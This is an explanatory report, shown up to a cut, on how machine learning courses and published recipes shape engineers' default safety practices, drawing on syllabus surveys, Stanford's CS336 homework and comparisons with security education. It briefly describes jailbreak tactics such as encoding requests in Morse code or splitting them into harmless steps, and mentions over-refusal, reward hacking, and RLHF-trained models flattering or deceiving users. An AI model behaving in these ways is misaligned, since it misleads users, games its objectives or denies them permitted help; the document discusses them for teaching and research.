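# How machine learning courses shape the safety techniques practitioners use by default

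## Teaching, defaults and the methods in question

Machine learning engineers learn from university courses, textbooks, online lessons and published code. Much of this material now covers the methods that turn a raw language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text, into an assistant that answers questions. Some of these methods can make a model safer as well as more useful, so a course can teach them for either reason or both. It is less clear how this teaching affects what engineers later do about safety when nobody gives them instructions.

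Suppose a retailer hires a recent graduate to build a customer service chatbot from a model that anyone can download, and leaves the choice of method to the graduate. The graduate collects a few thousand good answers from past conversations and trains the model to imitate them, then trains it further on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, so that it favours the better kind. The graduate runs a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, sees that the score has gone up, and hands the model over. Nobody has checked whether the chatbot still refuses to help with something dangerous, tried to trick it, or arranged to spot problems once customers start using it.

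The graduate is imaginary, but the sequence follows a published recipe. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a small open model on about 200,000 example conversations, then on rated answers to 64,000 prompts, and judged the result mainly on two chat benchmarks. Each run typically took two to four hours on 16 data-centre chips. They wrote that their concern was helpfulness, that they had not considered whether the model gave harmful or illegal advice, and that safety was an important subject for future work. They also released the code, the data and tutorials, and someone who runs the code without reading the paper may not know that the recipe leaves out safety.

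The omission can matter even when the new training data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on ordinary, benign datasets can weaken the safety behaviour it already had. This does not always happen. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited publicly available fine-tuned models and found a lower average safety score in one small-model family but not in another. The retailer's chatbot may therefore have kept its safety behaviour, but the graduate cannot tell from the benchmark.

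A default technique is the method a practitioner uses when no employer, client or rule requires a particular one. The graduate's defaults were two kinds of training and a benchmark. A default differs from what a person knows or believes. The graduate may be able to explain three ways of testing for harmful behaviour, and might have used one if the retailer had asked.

### Methods for training a model

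Post-training is all the training that follows the initial text-prediction stage. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts paired with good answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives an article and a request to summarise it. Before SFT, the model would probably continue writing the article. SFT teaches it to carry out the request.

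Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can describe. People compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The score only approximates what people want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that models trained this way sometimes pander to the user.

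Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a separate scoring model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which takes less computing and leaves fewer parts to go wrong. The preferences don't have to come from people. Tunstall and colleagues used ratings by GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the learned score with an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem, for example, and earns a reward if its answer matches the known one. RLVR works well where a program can verify the answer. Writing a check for reckless medical advice is much harder.

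An alignment method is a training method meant to make a model behave as people intend, and RLHF and DPO are the usual examples. The same methods also improve performance. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes post-training as a way to make models "more useful for downstream tasks", and adds that training on preferences brings a smaller gain in capability along with the alignment. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO to one small model with the aim of improving both safety and helpfulness. What a model learns depends largely on the data. The same algorithm can train it to decline dangerous requests or to use a warmer tone, depending on which responses the preference pairs favour.

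It therefore makes sense to classify a method by how a teacher presents it. A method is a capability tool when it is taught as a way to make a model more useful or raise its task scores, and an oversight tool when it is taught as a way to detect, limit or correct what a model does wrong. DPO, for example, can be taught as a capability tool in one lecture and as an oversight tool in the next.

### Methods for checking a model

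A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves harmfully or against instructions, not how capable it is. The tester might send a fixed list of harmful requests and count how often the model complies, then send harmless ones to see whether it refuses too much. Results on one list can mislead. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, calls a single safety benchmark an unreliable summary and uses several.

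Red-teaming is a more open search for weaknesses, in which people try to make the model misbehave. A red team changes its approach as it goes. It might put a forbidden request into Morse code or a language that was rare in the training data, or break the request into steps that each look harmless.

Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a particular output. Researchers study the model's computation, hoping to find problems that test questions missed. These methods are still uncommon, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody has shown they are competitive with other ways of evaluating a model. Few people would expect the retailer's graduate to attempt interpretability work.

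Monitoring means inspecting a system while it runs for performance or safety problems. For a shop's chatbot, it could be as simple as a filter on messages to and from customers, a log that someone reads, and a way to turn the chatbot off.

### How teaching could form a default, and what else could

The simplest way a course can influence which safety techniques practitioners use by default is to mention them. A student who never hears of red-teaming in a course has to learn about it elsewhere. But a mention alone probably has little effect, since a lecturer can name a method on one slide and never return to it.

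Copied code may shape defaults more than teaching does. Adapting a working training script to new data is easier than writing one from scratch, and whole recipes spread this way. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the OLMo 2 language models were post-trained with the *Tulu 3* recipe of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, with adapted data. If the original script ends with a chat benchmark, the copy will too, and the person copying it can leave out a safety test without ever deciding to.

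Practice makes a method easier to use again. Someone who has used DPO in two homework assignments knows roughly how long it takes and which errors to expect, and will try it before a method they have only read about. Grading also influences when students consider the work finished. If marks depend on a benchmark score, students have good reason to stop once the score is high enough.

Teachers and authors use "alignment" to mean different things. For Xiao and Zhu, the goal of alignment is a model that is "both helpful and safe". Tunstall and colleagues used "intent alignment" to mean helpfulness and left safety out. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) uses nanochat, a small open codebase by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, to illustrate alignment concepts. Nanochat's optional reinforcement learning stage gives the model one point for a correct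 answer to a school mathematics problem and nothing for a wrong one. A student who has "done alignment" in this last sense has trained a model on word problems, but could believe that the course had covered safety.

Causes other than teaching could produce the same habits, most obviously employers. Several large AI developers have published safety frameworks, which commonly call for testing models for dangerous capabilities and, once safeguards are in place, reassessing the remaining risk, often with red-teaming. These tests don't count as defaults while the framework requires them. But an engineer who spends two years under such rules may keep testing in a later job where nobody asks for it.

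Regulation could create a similar habit. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents. These rules apply mostly to the companies that make large models, so they would probably affect a retailer adapting one only indirectly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how such laws would affect risk management.

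The influence of software libraries is harder to separate from that of teaching, because courses teach with them. Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with TRL, an open library for this kind of training. People tend to do what their library makes easy, whether they first used it in a course or at work. This could also favour safety. *SafeTune* combines repair methods, evaluation and deployment safeguards in one workflow, which makes checking easier.

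The most troublesome alternative explanation is self-selection. Students who choose an elective on AI safety probably cared about safety before they enrolled. If they later run more safety tests than their classmates, the course may have taught them the habit, or it may have changed nothing. Researchers can't easily distinguish these possibilities by surveying graduates. They can do so by randomly assigning people to different lessons, though such experiments usually follow people for a much shorter time.

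### Four questions for reading teaching material

Since the name of a method reveals so little about how someone teaches it, four questions help in reading a syllabus, a chapter or a tutorial:

1. What purpose does the author or teacher give for the method?
2. Which score decides whether the work has succeeded?
3. Is the safety part required or optional?
4. Must students look for failures that the score misses?

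The Zephyr paper is a fair test of these questions, although it is research and not a course. It gives helpfulness as its purpose and measures success with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4. It has no safety part that could be optional. The fourth question is harder to answer because the paper does look beyond its headline numbers. It reports that Zephyr is much worse at mathematics and coding, and cautions that AlpacaEval's prompts may not represent real use. It looks for failures of ability but not for harmful behaviour. On balance, the paper presents DPO as a capability tool, though a reader could reasonably answer "partly" to the last question.

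Most real course material will need this sort of judgement. One method can serve both purposes in the same lesson, and a teacher may spend an hour on harmful outputs that the written syllabus never lists. An optional exercise might be the one everybody remembers. The answers describe only what teachers presented to students, so they are not evidence of what the students did later.

### Why compare with computer security

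Researchers have studied teaching and habits more closely in computer security than in machine learning. Working code can be insecure without anyone noticing, just as a chatbot with a good benchmark score can have a hidden weakness. For example, the C function strcpy copies text from one place in memory to another without checking that it fits. With ordinary input, a student's program that uses strcpy runs correctly and can get full marks. Input that is too long can overwrite neighbouring memory, which may let an attacker run their own commands. Functions like strcpy, which easily create security holes when used carelessly, are called unsafe functions.

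Universities have also long treated security as something to add later. In *How Secure are our Computer Systems Courses?*, Almansoori, Lam and colleagues (2020) described introductory systems courses at leading US universities as concerned with functionality and efficiency, with security mostly left to upper-level electives. At many of these universities, a student could graduate in computer science without taking a security course. Almansoori and colleagues also compared instructors' code with students' code, but warned that a correlation between the two could not establish the cause. The alternative to separate electives is embedded teaching, which covers security, safety or ethics inside the technical course itself. Anyone who designs a machine learning course faces a similar choice.

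The comparison is weakest on what a good course would teach instead. Almansoori and colleagues could list a safer replacement or a precaution for each unsafe function, such as using fgets instead of gets, using strtol instead of atoi, or checking the size of the destination before calling memcpy. The Morris worm exploited a buffer overflow, the kind of flaw that strcpy can cause, in 1988. A lecturer who doesn't mention the danger today leaves out something the field has known for decades.

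Nobody can yet write such a table for alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a limitation for every technical safeguard in its table. For instance, RLHF can produce flattery or deception, and models trained against known attacks remain vulnerable to new ones. Instructors who omit interpretability may have sensibly judged that it isn't ready for beginners. That reason is weaker for omitting safety evaluation, since a student can run a public test set in an afternoon, even if a good result proves only a little.

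Evidence is also easier to collect in security. A simple program can search a folder of student code and list every call to strcpy. When a safety test is missing, researchers cannot tell from the code alone whether the student forgot it, ran it somewhere else or decided that the model did not need it.

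## How often syllabuses include AI safety and computer security

Syllabuses are the easiest part of a course to study from outside, because universities publish thousands of them and a researcher can read hundreds in the time it takes to sit through one course. Several teams have used them to count how many computing courses mention AI ethics. Counts of AI safety are much rarer, and none of the surveys below includes a separate figure for RLHF, DPO or red-teaming. The surveys therefore provide only indirect evidence about whether courses teach alignment methods, and that evidence depends on what each team counted as ethics.

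### Counting ethics, with safety inside it

The largest count comes from India, where Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi (2025) reviewed 3,395 syllabuses from computer science and related subjects for *AI Ethics Education in India*. They started from the top 100 engineering institutions in the national ranking and looked first for a dedicated AI degree, then for one in computer science or a neighbouring field. If a university's website had no syllabuses, they tried the web pages of its AI lecturers. Two researchers read the documents by hand and cross-checked the results. A course counted if its stated aims touched on a recognised theme such as bias, privacy, or the safety and security of intelligent systems, even if its title didn't include "ethics".

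AI ethics appeared in 75 of the syllabuses examined, or 2.21%. Of those, 60% gave it one session and 20% gave it two. Only five courses (7%) covered AI ethics throughout.

Mittal and colleagues placed 12 of the 75 syllabuses (16%), or 0.35% of all 3,395, under "AI safety and robustness", a heading that covered reliability, secure behaviour, safe reinforcement learning and resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. About eight came under a heading for generative AI, which included misinformation, value misalignment and prompt injection (hiding instructions for a model in the text it reads). The two headings may overlap, so between 12 and about 20 syllabuses came under at least one of them, or at most about 0.6% of the total.

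The 0.35% is easy to misuse because it is a share of all computing courses, including ones such as databases that nobody expects to cover AI safety. A share of machine learning courses would be more informative, but Mittal and colleagues don't report one. They present their totals as a preliminary snapshot and don't claim that the sample is representative. Fewer than half of the 100 institutions had put their curricula online, and the collection probably contains too many instructors who are comfortable sharing their materials. The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Instructors who publish a detailed syllabus may take more trouble over ethics than those who don't, which would make 2.21% too high. But a short course description can easily leave out a lecture that took place, which would make it too low.

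*How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026) examined 955 syllabuses for AI-related courses at top US universities and found AI ethics in 83, about 8.7%. Most of these courses again gave it one or two sessions. The US share is four times the Indian one, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Indian review started from computing courses and the US review from AI courses. The common themes in the US courses were bias, privacy, transparency and social impact, but not safety.

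Other researchers have looked at courses they already knew to be about ethics. For *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gathered 24 syllabuses from 16 US institutions, partly by asking at a conference and partly by searching for phrases such as "ML fairness course syllabus". They used a language model to count themes, then checked the counts by hand because its first counts exceeded the number of syllabuses in the dataset. Of the 18 graduate courses, ten focused on fairness, eight on ethics, five on transparency and four on accountability. The less common themes included robustness, but not safety or alignment. That isn't surprising given the search terms, and a sample collected this way can't show how common such courses are.

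Degree requirements matter because compulsory courses reach students who would not have chosen the subject. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S*, searched the websites of 569 institutions that together produced 86% of US computer science graduates in 2023. By April 2026 they had found 73 undergraduate majors in AI, up from 62 at the end of January, and could analyse the requirements of 66. Of these, 37.9% required a course in responsible or ethical AI, while 77% required one in machine learning. Among 87 AI minors, which are shorter secondary programmes, 24.1% had an ethics requirement.

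Those shares are much higher than 8.7%, but a degree can require one ethics course while the rest of its courses never mention the subject. Muzny and colleagues had no category for safety, so they would have had to file a compulsory AI safety course under "responsible/ethical" or "miscellaneous". They also did not look for safety lectures inside machine learning courses. The results for ordinary computer science degrees are similar. *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'* (2025) reviewed 250 bachelor's programmes worldwide and found that 33% required a computing ethics course, while almost half of the universities offered none.

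### Courses that require students to test something

Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Prompting*, address safety practice more directly. They define AI safety education as teaching people to recognise common failures, plan simple evaluations and propose remedies, and they distinguish it from AI ethics, which deals with values, norms and effects on society. They reviewed public syllabuses and course pages and rated nine offerings by whether students had to do technical safety work, such as adversarial testing, red-teaming, auditing a model for bias or replicating a research paper.

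| Course or programme | Technical practice |
|---|---|
| Stanford, Introduction to AI Safety | Yes |
| UC Berkeley, student-led introduction to AI safety | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon, Trustworthy AI | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact, alignment and governance courses outside universities | Partial |
| Princeton, AI Safety | Limited |
| MIT, ethics courses for engineers | Limited |
| University of Tokyo, AI and Social Justice | Limited |
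| University of Tsukuba, Human-Centered AI | Limited or varies |
| Tokyo and Kyoto, workshops and seminars | Limited |

A "yes" means the practice is required and substantial, and "limited" means little or none. Three of the nine offerings were rated "yes", but this share can't be generalized to all AI safety courses, because Tan and colleagues call their scan "illustrative rather than exhaustive" and don't say how they chose the nine.

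Two of the ratings are also doubtful. Tan and colleagues write that every entry outside Japan has at least partial technical practice, yet they rate Princeton and MIT "limited" in their table. They also write that the Princeton seminar includes coding projects that replicate or extend safety papers. Still, the comparison is useful because it separates hearing about safety from practising it, which the larger surveys mostly don't do. Tan and colleagues found that courses in Japan leaned towards ethics and general literacy, with fewer chances to plan or run an evaluation.

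### What the earlier surveys counted

It is hard to tell whether coverage has grown, because older surveys are difficult to compare with the new ones. *Integrating Ethics within Machine-Learning Courses* (Saltz and colleagues, 2019) covered the AI, machine learning and data science courses at the 20 top-ranked US computer science programmes. Of the 186 courses, 36 mentioned an ethics-related topic in the syllabus or description. Among the technical courses alone, the share was 12%. *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020) covered 115 technology ethics syllabuses that instructors had added to a public list.

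In *More Than "If Time Allows"*, Garrett, Beard and Fiesler (2020) then drew the AI courses from both collections, which gave them 31 standalone AI ethics courses and 20 technical courses with some ethics in them. They coded the two groups separately, and two researchers settled disagreements by discussion.

Saltz and colleagues found ethics content in 36 of 186 courses (19%) in 2019, and Aljedaani and Parthasarathy found it in 83 of 955 (8.7%) in 2026. These figures don't establish a decline, because Saltz and colleagues looked only at 20 leading programmes, included data science, and deliberately counted a course as having ethics content when in doubt, while Aljedaani and Parthasarathy drew on a much larger pool. But the figures also give no support to the idea that ethics has spread through technical AI courses.

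The topics have probably changed more. Of the 31 ethics courses that Garrett and colleagues coded, 87% covered bias, 71% automation and robots, and 32% privacy. Safety had no category of its own. The closest was "future of AI", which appeared in 26% of courses and included both the possibility of superintelligence and the future of jobs. Garrett and colleagues put discussions of AI as an existential threat under philosophy. In the technical courses, the usual topics were bias, fairness and privacy. Five years later, Mittal and colleagues had one heading for safety and robustness and another for generative AI. Some of the difference must come from the researchers looking for different things in different countries, but newer topics such as prompt injection could hardly have appeared on a 2020 syllabus.

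### Security as a required subject

Computer security has a longer record than AI safety. In *Computer Security in Introductory Programming Classes*, Bishop (1997) argued that security education begins in the first and second programming courses, because most insecure software comes from people who know their own field well but little about security. Bishop wrote that any serious attempt at improvement had to start with how those courses taught design and programming.

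Sixteen years later the idea reached the main curriculum guidelines. About once a decade, a task force led by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, recommends what a computer science degree should contain. The 2013 edition, CS2013, added "Information Assurance and Security" as a knowledge area, the guidelines' term for a major division of the subject. *Teaching Secure Coding* (Taylor, Bishop and colleagues, 2013) noted that the draft recommended teaching security throughout the undergraduate curriculum. The final version relied mostly on this embedded teaching. It gave the new area nine core hours and spread another 63.5 hours of security across other areas, according to *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (Crick, Davenport and colleagues, 2019).

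Few leading US universities have required computer science students to take a security course. Bertram (2016), in *The Shocking Data Security Gap in Computer Science Education*, reported a survey in which none of the top ten US computer science programmes, and only three of the top 50, required one. The survey came from CloudPassage, a security company with an interest in an alarming result. Cable (2024), in *We Must Consider Software Developers a Key Part of the Cybersecurity Workforce*, wrote for the US government's cybersecurity agency that 23 of the top 24 universities did not require a security course, the same number as four and a half years earlier.

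Britain appears to have done much better than the United States, though the two countries' figures measure different things. Crick and colleagues cited research that found mandatory security content in 61% of UK computing degrees, and they considered this a lower bound because it came from an automated search of public web pages. The British figure includes degrees with any compulsory security content, while the American ones include only degrees that require a whole security course. A degree with four compulsory lectures on buffer overflows in its operating systems course would therefore count towards the British figure but not the American ones. Some of the gap is real, perhaps most of it, but nobody can tell how much from these numbers.

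Surveys that count course titles can also understate how much AI safety is taught. A department that covers safety evaluation in its main machine learning course could reach more students than one with a separate elective, yet score lower in such a survey.

### Whether guidelines change what departments teach

Crick and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to accreditation, the process by which an outside body approves a degree. Since 2010, BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT in Britain, has required the degrees it accredits to cover information security, and it expanded the requirement in 2015. A university must show that it teaches and assesses the material for every student, whatever options they choose, which is a stricter test than listing it on a syllabus. BCS made 70 accreditation visits between autumn 2015 and autumn 2018. It found that 54 institutions met its expectations on security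 and told the other 16 to take action, four of them within 90 days. After those four responded, BCS still refused accreditation to four of their programmes.

In the United States, ACM writes curriculum guidelines but doesn't accredit degrees. ABET does, and it began to require "principles and practices for secure computing" only in its 2019–20 cycle, six years after ACM's CS2013 guidelines.

Accreditation is a plausible explanation, since a department can ignore a guideline without consequence but may lose something if it fails an accreditation visit. However, the evidence is limited. Crick and colleagues compare two countries using mismatched measures, and they give no figure for British degrees before the requirement, so the 54 successful institutions may include many that would have taught security anyway. All four authors disclose that they held or had held senior positions at BCS.

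Cable's count also fits the theory poorly. By 2024 the ABET rule had been in force for several years, and 23 of the 24 universities still required no security course. This could be another effect of measurement, because a department can satisfy ABET by covering secure computing within its other courses. The rule may also have changed little. At a workshop that Cable describes, educators gave other reasons why security remains an elective: computer scientists regard it as a specialism, many lecturers never learned it, and employers don't tell universities that they look for it when hiring developers. The participants did suggest accreditation as one remedy.

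CS2023, the latest general guidelines, assigns AI 12 of its 270 core hours, the teaching that every computer science graduate should receive. Muzny and colleagues list the 12 units into which the guidelines divide AI, from search and machine learning to robotics. None of them is a safety unit. The nearest is "applications and societal impact", one of the five units that belong in the core. Mittal and colleagues describe AI ethics as a core requirement of CS2023 and note that its essential topics include the ethical problems of deep generative models, such as language models and deepfakes. Security remains a separate knowledge area. A department could probably meet these guidelines without having students red-team a model.

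There is little sign so far that CS2023 has changed courses. Of the 75 Indian syllabuses with ethics content that Mittal and colleagues collected in June 2025, only 11% covered concerns specific to generative AI, but universities often take years to revise a degree. Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of any university applying the ACM guidelines to its whole curriculum. They also describe a 2026 study that found existing AI courses well aligned with CS2023, though it only counted words and grouped courses with similar names. Even a close match would not show that the guidelines shaped the courses, since the people who write guidelines come from universities and know what their departments already teach.

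*Cybersecurity Study Programs* (2024) examined 101 cybersecurity programmes in 24 countries and concluded that top-ranked universities had not fully implemented the specialist guidelines, even though a department creating a whole cybersecurity degree has good reason to consult them. Some programmes had "cyber" in the name but lacked essential elements.

### From a listed topic to a practised skill

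A topic can appear on a syllabus without students having to use it. None of the 75 Indian syllabuses listed an assessment specifically on AI ethics, and more than 90% listed no reading on it beyond general AI textbooks. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that an exam may have included an ethics question that the syllabus did not mention.

In *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026) drew on a registry of 335 courses, confirmed 16 as relevant, and have so far mapped six in depth, using syllabuses, learning objectives and assignments. All six covered harms such as bias and privacy risks, but this was a condition for inclusion, so it doesn't show how common such coverage is. Communication, critical evaluation and ethical reasoning appeared in projects and discussions, but instructors rarely said they would assess these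 skills. Courses with more technical depth tended to emphasise model evaluation and error analysis, which are closer to what a safety test requires. Six courses are too few to generalise from, and Zare and colleagues present the work as unfinished.

Syllabus counts can also understate coverage. Garrett and colleagues point out that a syllabus with no ethics topics doesn't prove that the class never discussed ethics, only that ethics was not an explicit part of the course. For some technical courses, they had only a short description. Syllabus counts also weight all courses equally, so a seminar for 12 volunteers counts as much as a compulsory course for 500. A single change to the larger course could affect more future engineers than a dozen new electives, but would barely change the percentage.

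Researchers draw the line between ethics and safety in different places, and this is the hardest problem to correct. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to philosophical worries about existential risk, which later researchers turned into technical problems such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Ethics research has different motivations and scope, though the two fields share much of their vocabulary.

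These differences affect the counts. Mittal and colleagues treated safety as one topic within ethics, whereas Tan and colleagues kept the two apart. In *Mapping Social and Environmental Dimensions in AI Ethics Education*, Hooper (2026) sorted 285 topics from 24 recent AI ethics syllabuses into four groups: foundations, practical guidance, present-day issues and the distant future. Only nine topics, about 3%, fell into the distant-future group, which includes artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Hooper put security under practical guidance and biased systems under present-day issues, so topics that an engineer might call safety are spread across several groups, and the 3% figure does not measure safety's share of the teaching.

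Keyword searches of syllabuses are most likely to miss technical lessons on safety. For example, if students in a language model course spend two weeks training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the syllabus lists those weeks as "post-training", a researcher who searches for "ethics", "fairness", "responsible AI" or even "alignment" would miss the course.

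## What language model courses teach under the name of alignment

Slides and homework are a better guide to a course than its lecture titles, and many lecturers post both online. Stanford's CS336, in which students build a language model from scratch, is the best course to read closely. Three years of its schedules and the full text of its 2025 alignment homework are public, and people outside Stanford also follow the course. Over those years the staff first replaced the required work on RLHF with work on mathematics, then dropped the word "alignment" from most of the lecture titles.

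### How RLHF reached general courses

RLHF began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. Training on those choices taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a move that is hard to specify in code. Safety was part of the researchers' motive, as they worried that a system's objective might not match what people value.

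Researchers at OpenAI then applied the idea to summarising text and, in early 2022, to following instructions of every kind, which produced InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. That result gave engineers with no particular interest in safety a reason to learn RLHF.

Courses quickly took up training with human feedback. In winter 2022, Stanford's CS324 covered InstructGPT in its notes on adapting models. Princeton's graduate seminar COS 597G held a session on training with human feedback that autumn. By early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Stanford's main language processing course, CS224N, had a lecture on prompting, instruction fine-tuning (another name for SFT) and RLHF. DPO came out later that year, and lecturers added it to the same sequence of topics.

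The 2026 version of the CS224N lecture shows how that sequence has settled. In *Post-training*, Yang (2026) planned 15 minutes on instruction fine-tuning, 20 on RLHF, 5 on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 5 on the limits of reinforcement learning and reward models, 25 on DPO and 5 on where preference data comes from. The lecture opens with a problem of usefulness, which is that a model that predicts text doesn't necessarily help the person typing. Yang still illustrates invented facts with news stories from February 2023 about chatbot errors, so some of the slides are probably three years old.

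Lecturers also borrow slides from each other. Heintz (2026) used the same heading as Yang, "Language modeling ≠ assisting users", in *Fine-tuning and Alignment*, a lecture at Linköping University in Sweden, and credited slides by lecturers at three universities. Stanford's course on deep reinforcement learning (Stanford, 2025) used a lecture plan called "From Language Models to Assistants", with the same before-and-after puzzle as Yang. A framing that one lecturer chose in 2023 can therefore reach students in several courses.

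### CS336 from 2024 to 2026

| Year | Lectures on these methods | Required in Assignment 5 | Optional in Assignment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "Alignment" (two lectures) | Label instruction data; implement RLHF | Nothing listed |
| 2025 | "Alignment - SFT/RLHF"; "Alignment - RL" (two lectures) | SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | "Safety alignment methods such as DPO" |
| 2026 | "Mid/post-training (SFT/RLHF)"; "Post-training - RLVR"; "Alignment - multimodality" | As in 2025 | As in 2025 |

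The change to the homework in 2025 matters more than the new titles of 2026, though the titles are the most visible change. Stanford (2024) titled Assignment 5 "Alignment" and required every student to apply RLHF. Stanford (2025) renamed it "Alignment and Reasoning RL", required only the work on mathematics, and made alignment to human preferences an optional second part.

That optional part seems to be largely the old assignment. Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025) links to fine-tuning data in a spring 2024 folder, inside a subfolder whose name begins with "safety_augmented". Students in 2024 were therefore probably required to train on safety examples. It is less certain that they had to run safety tests, because the course page for that year doesn't list any.

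The staff don't explain the switch, but the timing suggests they were responding to new reasoning models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and the required handout names R1 and OpenAI's o1 as examples of what reinforcement learning with checkable answers can do. A ten-week course on building language models could hardly leave that out, but making room for it meant cutting other required work, so the staff made the older material optional.

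The 2026 titles may be more accurate. A reader's notes on one of the 2025 lectures called "Alignment - RL", published online as *CS336 Lecture 16*, summarise how the models R1, Kimi K1.5 and Qwen 3 were trained. "Post-training - RLVR" describes that material fairly and fits a distinction that other lecturers draw. Zhang, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (RLVR)*, assigned alignment, meaning helpfulness and safety, to RLHF, and reasoning to RLVR. By that definition, the required half of the CS336 alignment assignment does not cover alignment.

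Stanford's published schedule for 2026 still includes a lecture on RLHF and the optional homework on safety. The only lecture with "alignment" in its title is about multimodality (models that handle images or sound as well as text), so counting lecture titles would wrongly suggest that the course had nearly stopped teaching alignment.

The lectures have also covered more safety than the required homework has. In the 2025 lecture on SFT and RLHF, Tatsunori Hashimoto presented these methods as a way to gain tighter control over a model's outputs. Students heard that mixing about 500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data can make a model noticeably safer. The lecture also covered over-refusal and over-optimization. In over-refusal, a model refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. In over-optimization, a model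 trained too hard against a learned reward can keep raising its score while its answers get worse. Students could pass the required part of the assignment without using any of these lessons about oversight.

### What the required homework trains

Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025) starts from Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, a small model already trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Students measure how many competition problems it can solve. They then fine-tune it on worked solutions by R1 and try expert iteration, in which the model attempts each problem many times and is trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. They then implement group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. Students write most of the code themselves and are not allowed to use a library's ready-made training code.

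Students do have to look for mistakes. They read at least ten answers that the grading program rejected for their format and decide whether the model or the program was at fault, then do the same for answers in the right format that the program marked wrong. The staff also warn them that the improvement may make the method look more effective than it is. Earlier researchers found that this model, given only the question, is as accurate before reinforcement learning as it is with the assignment's prompt after more than 100 steps of it. Students later run that comparison themselves.

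These exercises teach students to be suspicious of scores, as anyone testing for safety also needs to be. But they only cover failures to do mathematics or to measure mathematical ability. They don't test whether the model will do something harmful, though such a test would be a little artificial for a small mathematics model with no safety training.

### What the optional homework adds

The supplement starts from a general model, Llama 3.1 8B, and aims for an assistant that follows instructions and refuses malicious ones. Students test it before and after fine-tuning on four benchmarks:

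- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge
- GSM8K, school mathematics problems
- AlpacaEval, general requests, on which a larger model compares the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's
- SimpleSafetyTests, harmful requests, on which the same larger model labels each answer safe or unsafe

For each benchmark, students read ten randomly chosen failures and describe them. For the two benchmarks that use a model as the judge, they also say whether they disagree with its judgments. The staff say the automatic safety judge is an imperfect substitute for people but spares students from reading dozens of disturbing exchanges.

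The next part is red-teaming. Each student names three further ways to misuse a language model, then tries to get their own fine-tuned model to help with three malicious tasks. They report which strategies they used, how long they tried and whether they succeeded. They then train the model with DPO on the "Helpful and Harmless" comparisons that Anthropic collected, and repeat the tests. The last question is about the "alignment tax", the loss of ability that sometimes comes with alignment training.

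This is a serious piece of safety teaching. Problems entirely about safety are worth 12 of the handout's 61 points, and the DPO problem includes another safety test. But the assignment is optional, so the marks matter little, and the work is expensive for someone learning alone. The fine-tuning step takes about 24 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, or roughly $50 to $80 at the hourly prices Stanford listed in June 2025. The safety judge needs two of these chips.

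Optional work is also easy to lose when another university borrows the course. NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026) adapts the CS336 alignment homework with Stanford's permission. The staff kept SFT and GRPO, added a number puzzle called Countdown, and left out the optional part on human preferences, telling students they could find it on Stanford's site. That was a natural choice for a course about reasoning, but it left the assignment with no work on aligning models to human preferences.

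### The formulas behind the homework

CS336 students implement SFT and GRPO in the required part and DPO in the supplement. The supplement also explains reward models and RLHF, because DPO is derived from them. In the formulas below, x is a prompt and y is an answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to y given x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before training began. All logarithms are natural.

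**Supervised fine-tuning.** The model reads a prompt and a good answer, and the loss measures how surprising it finds the answer:

loss = −Σ log π(next token | prompt and answer so far)

A token is a word or part of a word. The sum covers only the tokens of the answer, because the aim is not to teach the model to write prompts. If the model gives an answer's three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. Training lowers the loss by making the good answer more likely.

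**The reward model.** For each pair in which a person preferred one answer, y⁺, to another, y⁻, developers train the reward model r to give the preferred answer a higher score:

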